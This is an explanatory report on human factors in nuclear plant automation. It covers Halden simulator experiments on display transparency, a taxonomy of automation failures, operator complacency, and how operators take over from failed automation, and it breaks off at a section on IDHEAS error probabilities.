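Jamieson's slides contrast two ways of designing for automation. A designer can treat the automation as an opaque machine and make it visible, or treat it as a member of the team, which takes more than visibility. The slides list ten requirements for a good team player, from a 2004 paper by Klein and colleagues. The agent should make its status and intentions obvious, but it should also be predictable, accept direction, negotiate and help manage everyone's attention. The displays for the start-up agent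 did well on status and prediction, but operators complained that they wanted more control over the agent.

Transparency can still help when the automation is an agent. In the military experiments on the SAT model, participants who saw more of an agent's reasoning often made better decisions. Those participants were choosing whether to accept a plan, whereas the operators in 2009 mostly watched an agent that was already acting and stepped in when it stopped. The 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues found the same difference between judging an agent's proposals and only monitoring it. The operator's task may therefore matter as much as the kind of automation.

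The design of the displays is another strong candidate explanation, because a display can show a great deal during normal operation and still omit information that would improve performance in a disturbance. Operators liked the overview the displays gave and found them helpful for predicting what the agent would do next. But the agent paused because of problems, and its strategy was unclear when it did, so the displays were least helpful when the operators had to act.

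The human-centered automation experiments show how much the details of a design can matter. Explicit feedback had no clear effect in the first experiment. The researchers then identified changes that the interface needed, and the next experiment found a clear effect. If the program had ended after the first experiment, the result might have been taken as evidence against transparency for component-level automation. The Halden work described here did not include an equivalent second test of the start-up agent's displays.

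Familiarity may also have played a part. Operators have worked with controllers and interlocks for their whole careers, so a display of what these systems are doing adds to what they already know. Nobody in the 2009 crews had years of experience with an agent that runs the plant. Within one experiment, they had to learn what the agent was, how to read its displays and, in half the scenarios, how to do an unfamiliar job. The experiment would not have shown a benefit that takes months to develop.

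Finally, the experiment was small, with only nine crews. A comparison of each crew with and without transparent displays, at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit that averaged about 1.1 times its standard deviation across crews. For a benefit half that size, the chance would have been just over one in four. The effect of running two plants stood out clearly because it was about 1.3 standard deviations by the same measure. The researchers would probably have seen a similarly large benefit from the displays, but they could easily have missed a moderate one.

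The same problem affects the contrast between the experiments. A significant benefit in one experiment and a nonsignificant one in another do not show that the two benefits differ. Researchers would have to compare them directly, ideally with the same crews and similar scenarios. Experiment 3 differed from the component-level experiments in its automation and displays, and also in its staffing if it was the 2009 experiment.

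The data most directly support display design and the operators' monitoring role as explanations, but cannot rule out the others. Experiment 3 did not show a benefit from transparency for agents, but this does not prove that transparency is useless for them. To claim a benefit for a new procedure agent, a designer would need to test that agent with displays that explain its pauses and crews that have had time to get used to it.

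According to Skraaning, Halden's current program, which runs to 2026, instead studies how automation failures affect operators and which interventions help them cope. The researchers use a small modular reactor simulator with its original displays and test operators one at a time. Testing operators alone makes it easier to collect more data, but they have no colleague who might notice what they miss.

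### Simulator scores and error probabilities

None of the measures in these experiments is a human error probability. An OPAS score of 0.75 means that operators earned three quarters of the available points, not that they had a 25 percent chance of failing. They might have lost the other points by missing several minor checks that made no difference to the plant, or by omitting one action needed to prevent damage. Two displays could therefore produce the same average score with very different risks.

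Situation awareness scores are less direct evidence about human error. They measure what operators know, and the 2009 results suggest that operators can have a good overview of the plant and still do poorly at the tasks. The questions also had only three possible answers, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Workload ratings describe how hard the job felt, but a crew can succeed under strain or miss an alarm while relaxed.

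Response time has a more direct link to a risk model. Jamieson and Skraaning describe earlier Halden work on procedure automation in which researchers recorded it. Analysts using IDHEAS need to estimate the probability that a crew takes longer than the plant allows. If a display cuts the average response from ten minutes to eight, that probability may fall a good deal when the limit is twelve minutes, but hardly at all when the limit is an hour. They also need to know how much response times vary, because the slowest crews are the ones that run out of time.

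Counting failures directly would take many more runs. The nine crews in 2009 completed 72 scenario runs in total, far short of the 300 or so failure-free attempts needed to rule out a failure probability above 1 percent. The runs were also not independent, since each crew contributed eight. Researchers included difficult periods in the scenarios to bring out differences between crews and designs, so the scores do not reflect how often operators would get into trouble in an ordinary year at a real plant.

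## How operators notice that automation has failed

A crew can't isolate the demineralizer leak or trip the reactor until somebody notices a problem. Noticing depends on what the operators expect to see, whether any reading differs from that, what might hide the difference, and what leads them to look. A transparent display can help with each of these, but it can also go wrong along with the automation it describes.

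### Noticing the leak, step by step

An operator checking the tank level compares it with a remembered normal value, say 50 percent. Few operators would know how much make-up water is normal, because nobody needs to know that on an ordinary shift. In the earlier illustration, make-up added 5,400 gallons in an hour during the leak, compared with the usual 200. Only an operator who knew the usual amount would be alarmed, so a good display would show the two figures side by side.

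The signal that departs from normal is the make-up flow. To see how much earlier it appears than a falling level, suppose that the leak starts from nothing and grows by 1.5 gallons a minute every minute. The make-up supply can deliver 150 gallons a minute, and the tank holds 2,000 gallons at its target level. A low-level alarm sounds at 1,500 gallons, and the pumps are in danger below 500. (All these figures are illustrative, and they ignore the small usual flow.)

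| Minutes after the leak begins | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 | Make-up flow reaches 15 gallons a minute, more than four times the usual rate |
| 100 | Make-up flow reaches its maximum and the tank level begins to fall |
| 126 | The low-level alarm sounds |
| 145 | The pumps are in danger |

A crew has 135 minutes to find the leak or trip the reactor if it reacts when the make-up flow reaches 15 gallons a minute, but only 19 minutes if it waits for the level alarm.

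Several things can hide that early signal. The level control keeps the most familiar reading steady. Operators sometimes add water on purpose, for example to change the boron concentration, so a high flow may not indicate a fault. On a graph scaled to the full 150 gallons a minute, a flow of 15 is a small bump near the bottom.

Operators can notice an abnormal reading and still misjudge its cause because they have a more familiar explanation. In 2001, an Air Transat airliner was leaking fuel over the Atlantic. An automatic system moved fuel forward from a tank in the tail, which delayed the imbalance between the wings that would have exposed the leak. The pilots first noticed odd oil readings, which did not point clearly to a fuel leak. When the fuel readings became abnormal, the crew suspected a computer fault. The aircraft ran out of fuel and glided to a landing in the Azores.

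Finally, an operator needs a prompt to check, such as a routine round of readings, a colleague's remark, or water in a drain that should be dry. If the operator reads the make-up total once an hour, a leak that was large from the start would go unseen for half an hour on average and an hour at most.

With an alarm on make-up flow, operators would not have to rely on routine checks, but the alarm would also sound during some deliberate additions of water. If that happened once a month and a real leak occurred once in a hundred years, the crew would hear 1,200 false alarms for every true one, and operators learn to silence an alarm like that. Designers could suppress the alarm during deliberate additions, but it would then miss a leak that started during one.

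### Four classes of failure

The level control did what its designers intended, so whether it "failed" in this case depends on the definition of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly or too broadly, and that either definition limits what models of human performance can explain. They use three aviation events to challenge the narrow definition, under which only a fault in the automation itself would count.

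Their alternative, which Skraaning reproduced in a 2024 talk, is a taxonomy of failure mechanisms with four classes. The table lists some of the mechanisms in each class and adds an assessment, not part of the taxonomy, of what a display of the automation's state could reveal.

| Class | Some of its mechanisms | Could a display of the automation's state reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | Programming error, broken hardware, loss of power | Often, provided the display does not depend on the part that failed |
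| Systemic automation failure | Bad sensor input, a hidden equipment fault, automatic systems that work against each other, operation outside the design basis | Sometimes; the answer differs from one mechanism to the next |
| Breakdown of human-automation interaction | Hidden modes, misleading advice, blocked operator actions, excessive complexity | It can reveal a mode or a block, but it cannot correct bad advice or simplify the design |
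| Human or organizational slip or misconception | Wrong settings, accidental switch-off, poor training, fatigue, unsuitable policies | It can reveal a wrong setting or a controller left off, but not the fatigue or poor training behind it |

In a simple failure, the level controller loses power and the make-up valve stays shut. A display with its own power supply could show that the controller is dead. A programming error is harder to spot because a screen can show the controller's output accurately even when that output is wrong, so the operator has to know what the output should have been.

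Poor transparency is one of the mechanisms in the interaction class. Skraaning describes it as automation in which any of the six items that define transparency are "unsuitably hidden from operators". A display that shows all six items removes this mechanism almost by definition, but not others in the class, such as automation that blocks an action the operator needs to take.

The masked leak belongs to the systemic class and fits two of its mechanisms. The level control hides an equipment fault, and it also keeps operating toward its general goal, a level of 50 percent, without detecting the fault. A transparent display is most useful in this case because the make-up flow accurately measures how much the control is compensating.

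Operators would need different information to notice other systemic failures. For example, a second controller might divert water away from the tank when the level is too high, and its own sensor might wrongly read high. It would then send water out while the level control brought water in. Each controller would be responding correctly to its own reading, so an operator would see the conflict only on a display that showed both together.

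When automation runs outside its design basis, the operator needs to see the limits. A reading of 140 gallons a minute is hard to interpret without the maximum of 150 next to it. Skraaning also lists hidden vulnerabilities in the control logic that cause problems only under special circumstances. No display can warn of a specific flaw that its designers did not know about, but one that shows the automation's effects might let an operator see that something is unusual.

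### When the display and the controller share a sensor

Bad sensor input is the hardest case for transparency, because the display may use the same measurement as the controller. The next table compares three situations, again with illustrative figures. The controller opens the make-up valve further as the measured level drops below its 50 percent target, and a shortfall of one percentage point produces a flow of 90 gallons a minute.

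| Situation | True level | Displayed level | Make-up flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of 90 gallons a minute, sensor working | Steady at 49% | 49% | 90 gallons a minute |
| Leak of 90 gallons a minute, sensor stuck at 50% | Falling | 50% | None |
| No leak, sensor stuck at 49% | Rising | 49% | 90 gallons a minute |

With the sensor stuck at 50 percent, the controller adds no water because the reading matches its target. The display would show automatic mode, a target and level of 50 percent, and a closed valve, all of which are consistent. Meanwhile the tank loses 90 gallons a minute, and the pumps are in danger after about 17 minutes. If the low-level alarm uses the same sensor, it will not sound. A more detailed explanation of the controller's logic would only make the display more convincing, because the controller is applying sound logic to a wrong reading.

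When the sensor is stuck at 49 percent, the display looks exactly as it does during a real leak. A crew might search for a leak while the tank overfills. An experienced operator who has seen sensors fail might instead dismiss a real leak as a bad reading.

An independent measurement can distinguish between the three. If one meter measures the flow into the demineralizers and another the flow out, a leak of 90 gallons a minute between them makes the two readings differ by that amount, whatever the level sensor shows. A second level sensor would also help, although if the two disagreed, the operator could not tell from them alone which was right. With a third, the operator can go with the majority, unless two of the sensors share a power supply or a pipe connection and fail together.

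Designers should show where the automation's information comes from and whether anything independent confirms it. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions on Operator Performance* (2025) discusses this problem at length, covering both degraded sensors and degraded controllers. One of its examples concerns how a failed sensor might affect an operator's assessment of a low pressurizer level. Brookhaven National Laboratory had published a draft of the report in 2010, and the NRC added the resulting guidelines on detecting and managing degraded conditions to its control-room design guidance in 2020.

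### Objections to the taxonomy

The journal that published the taxonomy invited commentaries, and fifteen followed. In one of them, *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, Mumaw (2024) sees some value in classifying failures but thinks human-factors specialists should concentrate on the interface. His examples are aviation cases in which crews were left with a wrong or incomplete understanding even when the automation worked as designed. He wants the interface to show the automation's state and targets, its limits and how close it is to them, whether its data are valid, and how to intervene.

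Data validity would matter most with a stuck level sensor, but it does not appear by name among the six items in the definition of transparency. Although it arguably belongs under inner workings, a designer working through the list could easily leave it out.

An alternative scheme from van Paassen (2024) applies to automation a framework that divides human performance into skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behavior. The scheme has four categories: basic, design-induced, coordination and systemic failures. These partly match the original classes, but as Skraaning and Jamieson read the scheme, a faulty sensor counts as a basic failure, not a systemic one. Some critics point out that the classes in the original taxonomy overlap. For example, accidentally switching off a controller counts as a human slip, but the cause may be a badly placed button. Investigators who classify the event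 as operator error could overlook the button's placement.

Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had built the taxonomy to help researchers design realistic experiments, not to explain accidents or assign blame. They reworded some entries and added mechanisms that the commentators had suggested. The overlaps do little harm when designing experiments, because an experimenter can test accidental switch-off whichever class it is in.

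Nobody has shown that operators perform differently with systemic and elementary failures, and this is the objection most relevant to error estimates. Operators might miss systemic failures more often, or they might do equally badly with both. Skraaning and Jamieson accept that evidence of a difference is missing. Without it, an analyst has no empirical basis for assigning the two classes different human error probabilities, however reasonable the distinction seems.

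Existing experiments are unlikely to fill the gap. One of the commentaries used the taxonomy to sort 93 failure events from research on automated driving and found only two studies that involved a systemic failure. In most of the others, the automation entered an unexpected or hidden mode.

### Complacency and the automation's track record

Even a display with independent measurements helps only if someone looks at it. In two classic experiments from 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used a simplified flight simulation with forty volunteers to study how an automatic system's reliability affects the people who monitor it. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected abnormal readings. The system sometimes missed one, and the participant had to notice and respond.

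For some participants, the system caught a constant share of the abnormal readings, either 87.5 percent or about 56 percent. For others, the share switched between those two values every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system had become much worse at catching its misses. They detected roughly a third of them, while participants with the variable system detected roughly four-fifths. Parasuraman and colleagues took this as evidence of "complacency", excessive reliance on automation that appears to be working.

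In the other experiment, participants only had to monitor the engine. They caught the automation's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Complacency therefore seems to depend on competition for attention, because busy people shift their attention away from a task that the automation appears to be handling.

This suggests that a control room crew is most likely to miss an automation failure when it is occupied with something else, such as a start-up or a second fault. Crews may also miss failures on a quiet shift, because people who watch for rare events over long periods tend to become less alert even without another task. The experiment's 30-minute sessions may have been too short to show this effect.

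The automation in the experiment also failed far more often than automation in a working plant does. Even at its more reliable setting, it missed about two abnormal readings every ten minutes. A tank's level control may work for years without a fault, so operators have much more reason to stop checking it.

Later researchers questioned whether the word "complacency" is fair. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, in a later experiment with 120 participants, define it as the "inability to detect an automation malfunction". By that definition, anyone who misses a malfunction is complacent, so complacency can't also explain why they missed it. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers should compare how often people check the automation with how often they ideally would, given everything else they have to watch. Someone who checks a very reliable automatic controller once an hour may be dividing their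 attention sensibly and still miss a fault that causes damage within 20 minutes.

If operators check the automation less often than they should, training or reminders might help. If they already check as often as is sensible, the only way to catch more failures is to make the failures easier to see or give operators fewer other things to watch.

Participants in the experiment could have caught the abnormal engine readings by looking at a gauge in plain view. During the masked leak, however, an operator can check the tank level, the natural place to look, and find nothing wrong. The experiments of Parasuraman and colleagues show how automation can lead people to look less, but they do not measure how often people miss a fault when the automation has also removed its most obvious sign.

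Results from a more realistic setting are disputed. Jamieson and Skraaning tested eight crews of three at Halden with four degrees of procedure automation. In each scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the software could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met. More automation did not significantly change how quickly or how well the crews responded. Critics replied that eight crews were too few to find a difference, and that after the first scenario no crew would be surprised by a stuck valve.

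Jamieson and Skraaning defended the study by pointing out that crews still varied widely in whether and when they closed the block valve that would have stopped the loss. Adding data from two more scenarios did not change the result. This answers the complaint about numbers better than the one about surprise, because every crew met a stuck valve in four scenarios. The study therefore provides little evidence of how a crew responds the first time it meets a fault it has no reason to expect, as in the leak.

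Adaptive automation shifts work between the operator and the software as conditions change. It is a more acceptable way to vary operators' experience and keep them alert than making a safety system less reliable. In a review of the research, the NRC found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. It also found limited evidence that adaptive automation helped operators recognize and recover from automation failures. An operator who regularly controls the tank level by hand would at least know how much make-up water the tank normally needs.

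### The HAMMSAT experiments

Halden's current studies address systemic failures directly, testing one operator at a time. They take place in HAMMSAT, a small satellite of the main simulator laboratory. The simulated plant there has a single small modular reactor, according to IFE's *Control Room and Interaction Design*.

According to Skraaning, a scenario might combine several systemic failures. Process faults occur that the automation cannot detect, and it continues to operate toward its programmed goals. It also masks some of the faults from the operator. Automatic systems counteract each other, and the automation has no means of detecting its own limitations. The researchers use the simulator's existing automatic functions, so they do not have to invent an artificial assistant that fails when the scenario requires it.

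The researchers plan to look for remedies only if systemic failures turn out to cause problems for operators. A more transparent display would be an obvious candidate, and they could use the simulator's original displays as the baseline.

At least two HAMMSAT experiments have taken place. IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2025* (2024) lists a talk by Skraaning, Odéen and Jamieson on May 6, 2025, about operators' responses to systemic failures in the "2nd HAMMSAT Experiment". Jamieson and Skraaning were also due to speak in that session on rethinking automation transparency. IFE's draft program for October 2026 lists a presentation by Skraaning and colleagues, "Making Sense of Automation", but the title does not indicate whether that work used HAMMSAT. Neither program includes findings, and no results from the HAMMSAT experiments appear to have been published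 openly as of early December 2026.

When results appear, the most useful for estimating error would be how many operators noticed each failure, how long they took, and which reading first made them suspicious. A single overall performance score would not distinguish operators who never noticed the failure from those who noticed it and chose the wrong response. A display of make-up flow might help the first group a great deal but not help the second at all.

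Comparing systemic and elementary failures on the same simulator would also show whether the taxonomy's classes matter to operators. Researchers would have to match the failures for difficulty, because a sudden loss of power and a slow leak differ in much more than class. The published description of HAMMSAT mentions only systemic failures.

A miss rate from HAMMSAT also does not translate directly into a human error probability for a crew. If one operator in five misses a failure, two operators checking independently would both miss it only one time in 25. But two people who look at the same stuck reading are not independent, so the true figure could be close to one in five. Testing operators alone therefore probably makes detection seem worse than it would be in a control room. Detection probably also seems better than it would be there, because operators who come to a laboratory that studies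 automation failures have good reason to look for one. Nobody has measured how large either effect is.

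## Taking over control after supervising automation

An operator who takes over from failed automation after supervising it may be "out of the loop", meaning that they have lost current knowledge of the process or practice in controlling it. In slides from 2000, Endsley divides this problem into detecting the failure and then working out the system's state. An alarm can alert the operator to the failure in a second, but understanding the state takes longer.

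### The parts of a takeover

Suppose a crew uses the Idaho prototype's run button to send coolant around the leaking demineralizer. One valve has to open a bypass and another close off the leaking section. The software stops partway through, and the crew has to finish the job. The table lists what finishing involves, with an assessment of how a display could help.

| Part of the takeover | In this example | What a transparent display can add | What training has to supply |
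|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding a picture of the plant | Check the tank level, the leak and the coolant flow | Current values and recent trends in one place | Knowledge of what is normal and how the readings relate |
| Finding out what the automation has done | Establish which valve has moved | A list of finished and unfinished steps, confirmed by sensors on the valves | Little, beyond knowing where to look |
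| Choosing a response | Finish the sequence, undo it or trip the reactor | The time left and the likely result of each option | Judgment, especially when no procedure fits |
| Acting | Move the valves in the right order and hold the tank level by hand | Confirmation that each action took effect | Practiced control |

A display helps operators most with finding out what the automation has done, because they can't learn from training which valve the software moved a minute ago. A mistake about this could be serious. If the bypass is still shut when the operator closes off the leaking section, the coolant has no path to flow through.

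In the earlier illustration, the crew had 19 minutes between the low-level alarm and danger to the pumps. Suppose the four parts take 4, 3, 5 and 2 minutes, or 14 in total. A display that halves the time for the first two would save 3.5 minutes. If the crew then spends two extra minutes reading the software's explanation before choosing a response, it loses more than half of that saving. Practice in choosing and acting could shorten the other two parts, which the display doesn't speed up.

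Nuclear crews also have an option that pilots lack, which is to trip the reactor before they fully understand what has happened. The fuel continues to produce heat after a trip, so the crew still has to keep it cool and find out what the automation left undone.

### Bainbridge on unused skills

In *Ironies of automation*, Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operator rather than remove them. To take over, an operator needs manual skill to stabilize the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault, but operators who only monitor get little practice in either.

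Bainbridge cited studies of process operators who had to move a plant from one steady level to another. Experienced operators took as few actions as possible, and the output moved smoothly to its new value. The output swung back and forth around the target when the operators were inexperienced. She warned that physical skills fade without use, particularly the sense of how far to move a control and when. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore control the plant like a beginner.

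The volume control tank shows how poor timing causes these swings. Suppose that each percentage point of level is 40 gallons, the level is 5 points low, and the operator adds water 100 gallons a minute faster than the tank loses it. The level reaches the target in two minutes. If the reading lags by a minute and the operator waits for it to reach the target, the tank takes in another 100 gallons and ends up 2.5 points too high. A practiced operator stops early to allow for the lag, but one who is out of practice overshoots, drains some water, and may then drain too much.

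Knowledge of the plant's present state also takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from failed automation doesn't get this time to prepare. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), a summary of her argument, adds that switching from monitoring to controlling takes time.

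Bainbridge writes that when manual control becomes necessary, something is probably wrong with the process, so the operator will need to take unusual actions and have more skill than normal. The passage is quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018), a blog post by a pilot, who contrasts this situation with switching off an autopilot when one chooses to. Practicing planned handovers may therefore do little to prepare a crew for a forced one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, "may need the greatest investment in human operator training".

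Some of her concern about manual skill probably applies less to a modern control room, where an operator can often type in a target value instead of adjusting a valve little by little. Her concern about diagnosis applies at least as much as before, because software now does more of it.

### Endsley and Kiris on passive supervision

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested what happens when people return to a task after automation has been doing it. Students worked on a navigation task with an expert system, software that recommends or makes decisions. Endsley and Kiris compared five levels of control, from the student deciding alone to the software deciding alone. The expert system then failed, and the students had to decide for themselves.

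Participants with lower situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. A later meta-analysis converted the results to rank correlations, which run from +1 to −1. The amount of automation had a correlation of −0.84 with both performance after the failure and situation awareness. These correlations measure how consistently performance fell as automation increased, not how many seconds participants lost.

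Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including poor vigilance and a change in the feedback people receive. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person choosing a route compares the options and remembers why one was better, but can watch software choose without doing either.

A transparent display can show a crew why the software selected a valve, but the crew may take in less from reading the reason than from working it out. That would limit how well the display can prepare them to take over. Having operators make some of the decisions themselves might keep them better prepared, but would give them more work during normal operation.

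The participants were students with a single task, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for any estimate of how much time a nuclear crew would lose.

### The lumberjack effect

Many later experiments compared different degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree if it does more of the work at a given stage, or if it also takes over later stages, from gathering and analyzing information through to choosing and carrying out actions. The "lumberjack effect", named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the prediction that a higher degree helps while the automation works and does more harm when it fails.

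Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe how their group tested the prediction in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Onnasch led the earlier work. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and calculated the rank correlation with each outcome. They then averaged the correlations:

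| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in routine use is the most certain result. The harm after a failure is less certain, because five of the nine experiments found it, three found practically no relationship, and one found the opposite. The researchers used one-sided significance tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. The p-value for the harm was 0.03, but it would be about 0.06 with the more usual two-sided test.

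The method also discarded the size of each effect. The researchers ranked two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. A significant delay of half a second therefore counted as much as one of five minutes, and a small experiment that failed to detect a real delay counted as showing no delay.

The sharpest claim in the 2014 analysis was that automation does the most harm when it crosses from analyzing a situation to selecting the action. Among six experiments that compared systems on either side of that line, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. However, the analysis's results for individual experiments show that only two of the six measured such performance, so very little evidence supports this figure.

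In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber had 30 participants do a dynamic control task at various levels of automation. Letting the computer carry out the actions helped most in normal conditions but made recovery worse when the automation failed. This suggests that the main risk with the Idaho software is at the run button, rather than at the recommendation, where the 2014 analysis would place it.

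### The Halden challenge

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack prediction with data from 2002, when licensed crews at Halden dealt with a stuck relief valve under four degrees of procedure automation. As described earlier, the crews' response to the failure did not change with more automation. Workload did not change significantly either, and situation awareness rose, contrary to the prediction.

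A routine test of the pressure relief system took up about the first half hour. The valve stuck during this test, and the crew was supposed to shut a separate block valve behind it. A disturbance followed, such as a leak in the turbine hall, and later the reactor tripped automatically. Both events activated the relief system again, so the stuck valve could drain coolant until the crew closed the block valve.

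The two sides tested different things:

| | 2014 meta-analysis | Halden experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Mostly students | Eight licensed crews |
| What failed | The automation, leaving people to do its task | A valve in the plant, which kept the procedure software from continuing |
| Routine performance | Better with more automation | Not measured |
| Performance after the failure | Worse on average | No significant change |
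| Situation awareness | Worse on average | Better, on a different kind of measure |

Wickens and colleagues saw a serious mismatch in the kind of failure studied. The procedure software neither broke down nor gave wrong advice, and working software might well help a crew manage a broken valve. One possible reply is that Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy of automation failures, described earlier, classifies automation's inability to cope with a plant fault as a systemic failure.

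Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different risks. The lumberjack effect is about people resuming a task that software used to do. At Halden, the crew was expected to close the block valve at every degree of automation, so they were not taking that task back from software. The Halden result is somewhat reassuring about equipment faults that occur while a crew is using automated procedures, but it is little evidence of how a crew would perform after losing the procedures themselves.

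The two sides also disagreed about how to measure situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers scored whether these ratings agreed with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. An operator taking over from automation needs to know the valve's actual position.

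Jamieson and Skraaning defended the questionnaire as a way to avoid interrupting crews during a scenario. It was developed from an eye-tracking measure that correlated moderately with a more conventional test of awareness in two studies. The correlation supports the eye-tracking measure, but not necessarily the questionnaire that replaced it.

They also report that a steady upward trend across the four degrees accounts for 30 percent of the variation in scores, with a p-value of 0.01. The statistics for the overall comparison in Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 slides imply about 11 percent, with a p-value of 0.05. The evidence that awareness improved is therefore weaker than the 30 percent figure suggests.

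Operators' ratings supported the lumberjack prediction. As automation increased, operators reported worse cooperation with it and more difficulty from being out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that dislike of an unfamiliar system could explain them. The ratings may still be an early sign of trouble, since experienced operators might sense that they were losing track before a fairly short test showed any effect on their performance.

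Jamieson and Skraaning maintained in their formal response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), that the lumberjack prediction lacks support in complex workplaces. They reanalyzed their data with two extra scenarios and found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They reported a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect, but that figure was calculated for an effect of a certain size, so the reanalysis is better evidence against a large delay than against a small one.

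### Other Halden evidence

Two further studies in the 2018 slides are relevant to the dispute. In one, the researchers searched the 2009 start-up experiment for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop. They looked for unusually poor awareness or task scores, and used interviews, video and a button that an expert pressed when a crew seemed to have lost track. They flagged 17 of 144 observations as probable cases. After experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected harm was absent.

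This search could find a crew that did much worse than the others, but it would miss a delay that affected every crew, because no single crew would stand out. The crews also had not used the start-up agent long enough for their skills to fade.

In the other study, the researchers tried to calculate the level of automation in six realistic scenarios from 1998. They counted how many automatic devices acted, for how long, and how often operators replaced them with manual actions. They could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios by changing the formula. An analyst would need a way to measure a plant's "degree of automation" before using it to predict takeover performance, and this study did not find one.

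In an earlier exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that experimental data could predict task performance in any reasonably complex system. The same doubt applies to their own null result, which came from one procedure system and one type of fault.

### Experts, crews or realistic plants

Expertise may explain why Halden found no harm, because licensed operators know what to do with a stuck valve. But the 2014 meta-analysis included a full-scope simulator study of airline pilots, which it cited as an example of automation that helped in routine use and hurt performance when it failed. Another study, of air traffic controllers, found no effect in either routine use or failure. Overall, the meta-analysis found no sign that expertise mattered, but it included only three studies of experts, probably too few to detect a difference.

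The pilot study also makes realism alone a less likely explanation. A nuclear task does not guarantee a good result either. Qing Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based versions of nuclear emergency procedures and found that more automation improved performance and lowered workload but reduced situation awareness, the opposite of the Halden result for awareness.

Crews might matter because a colleague can remember what the software did or take over other work while one operator catches up. The best available comparison is a 2002 experiment at a simulator of the French utility EDF, in which participants worked alone. More automated procedures made routine work more efficient and did not affect performance after a failure. So a crew doesn't seem necessary to keep automation from harming performance after a failure. However, judging from the statistics, there were only about six participants,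 and they were free to ignore the procedure software. The 2018 slides describe them as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another.

Work outside nuclear power hasn't settled the matter either. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues (2015) studied railway signaling and found that workload fell as automation increased, during both normal running and disruptions, and that performance was most consistent at the highest level of automation. However, the disruptions were to the timetable and not failures of the automation, so the study doesn't show how well operators take over when automation fails.

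The kind of failure is a better explanation than any of these three, because it differs so clearly between the two sides. Testing this explanation would require giving the same licensed crews both a broken valve and a failure of the procedure software, which nobody appears to have done.

### Measuring takeover time

Recent experiments have measured how quickly people respond while working with automation, but not how long they need to take over from it. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, part of an NRC series that began in 2022, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues report two studies of simulated emergency procedures. They examined software that waits for the operator's approval before acting and software that acts unless the operator objects. With the more independent software, participants responded faster on some tasks, but their workload did not consistently fall and sometimes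 rose. Participants who expected automation to be perfect had a higher workload and performed less consistently.

*Managing the unexpected* (2025), a process-control study, measured response time to different end points across scenarios. In one scenario, response time ended when the operator had set a nitrogen valve to the correct value. In another, it ended with the switch from a primary to a backup system. In a third, it ended with the operator's last activity before the temperature spiked, which may not mark a successful response. Because these times measure different things, an analyst should not pool them.

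Researchers studying a takeover would ideally record when the automation stopped, when an operator noticed, when the crew took its first correct action, and when the plant was stable. Suppose these happen at 0, 2, 9 and 20 minutes. A display that lists the software's finished steps should mainly shorten the seven minutes between noticing and acting, while better manual skill should mainly shorten the 11 minutes between acting and stabilizing the plant. Reporting only the 20-minute total would hide this difference. Timing only the first action would also hide it, because a hasty crew could act early and then spend longer correcting its mistake.

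There is little evidence on transparency itself. The 2014 meta-analysis found no evidence that clearer displays reduced the harm after a failure, but the researchers cautioned that they had too few studies to rule it out. A commentator on Skraaning and Jamieson's taxonomy noted that later reviews concluded that transparency improves recovery from failures. In the vehicle-control experiments he described, however, the "failures" were bad advice from the software, so participants had to reject a plan rather than resume control of a process.

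No openly published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied transparency and timed licensed nuclear operators as they took over from failed automation. One reason may be the number of crews such an experiment would need. A crew can be surprised by a particular failure only once, so researchers would need to give some crews the transparent display and others the ordinary one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation in takeover time, they would need about 17 crews in each group. At HAMMLAB's 2023 rate of seven licensed crews a year, testing them all would take almost five years.

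## How IDHEAS turns poor transparency into an error probability

An analyst using IDHEAS can estimate an error probability without running a takeover experiment. The NRC has published a list of adverse conditions with a number for each. The analyst picks the conditions that apply to the crew's situation and combines their numbers in a formula. Four of the conditions belong to the transparency factor.

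### The transparency factor and its attributes

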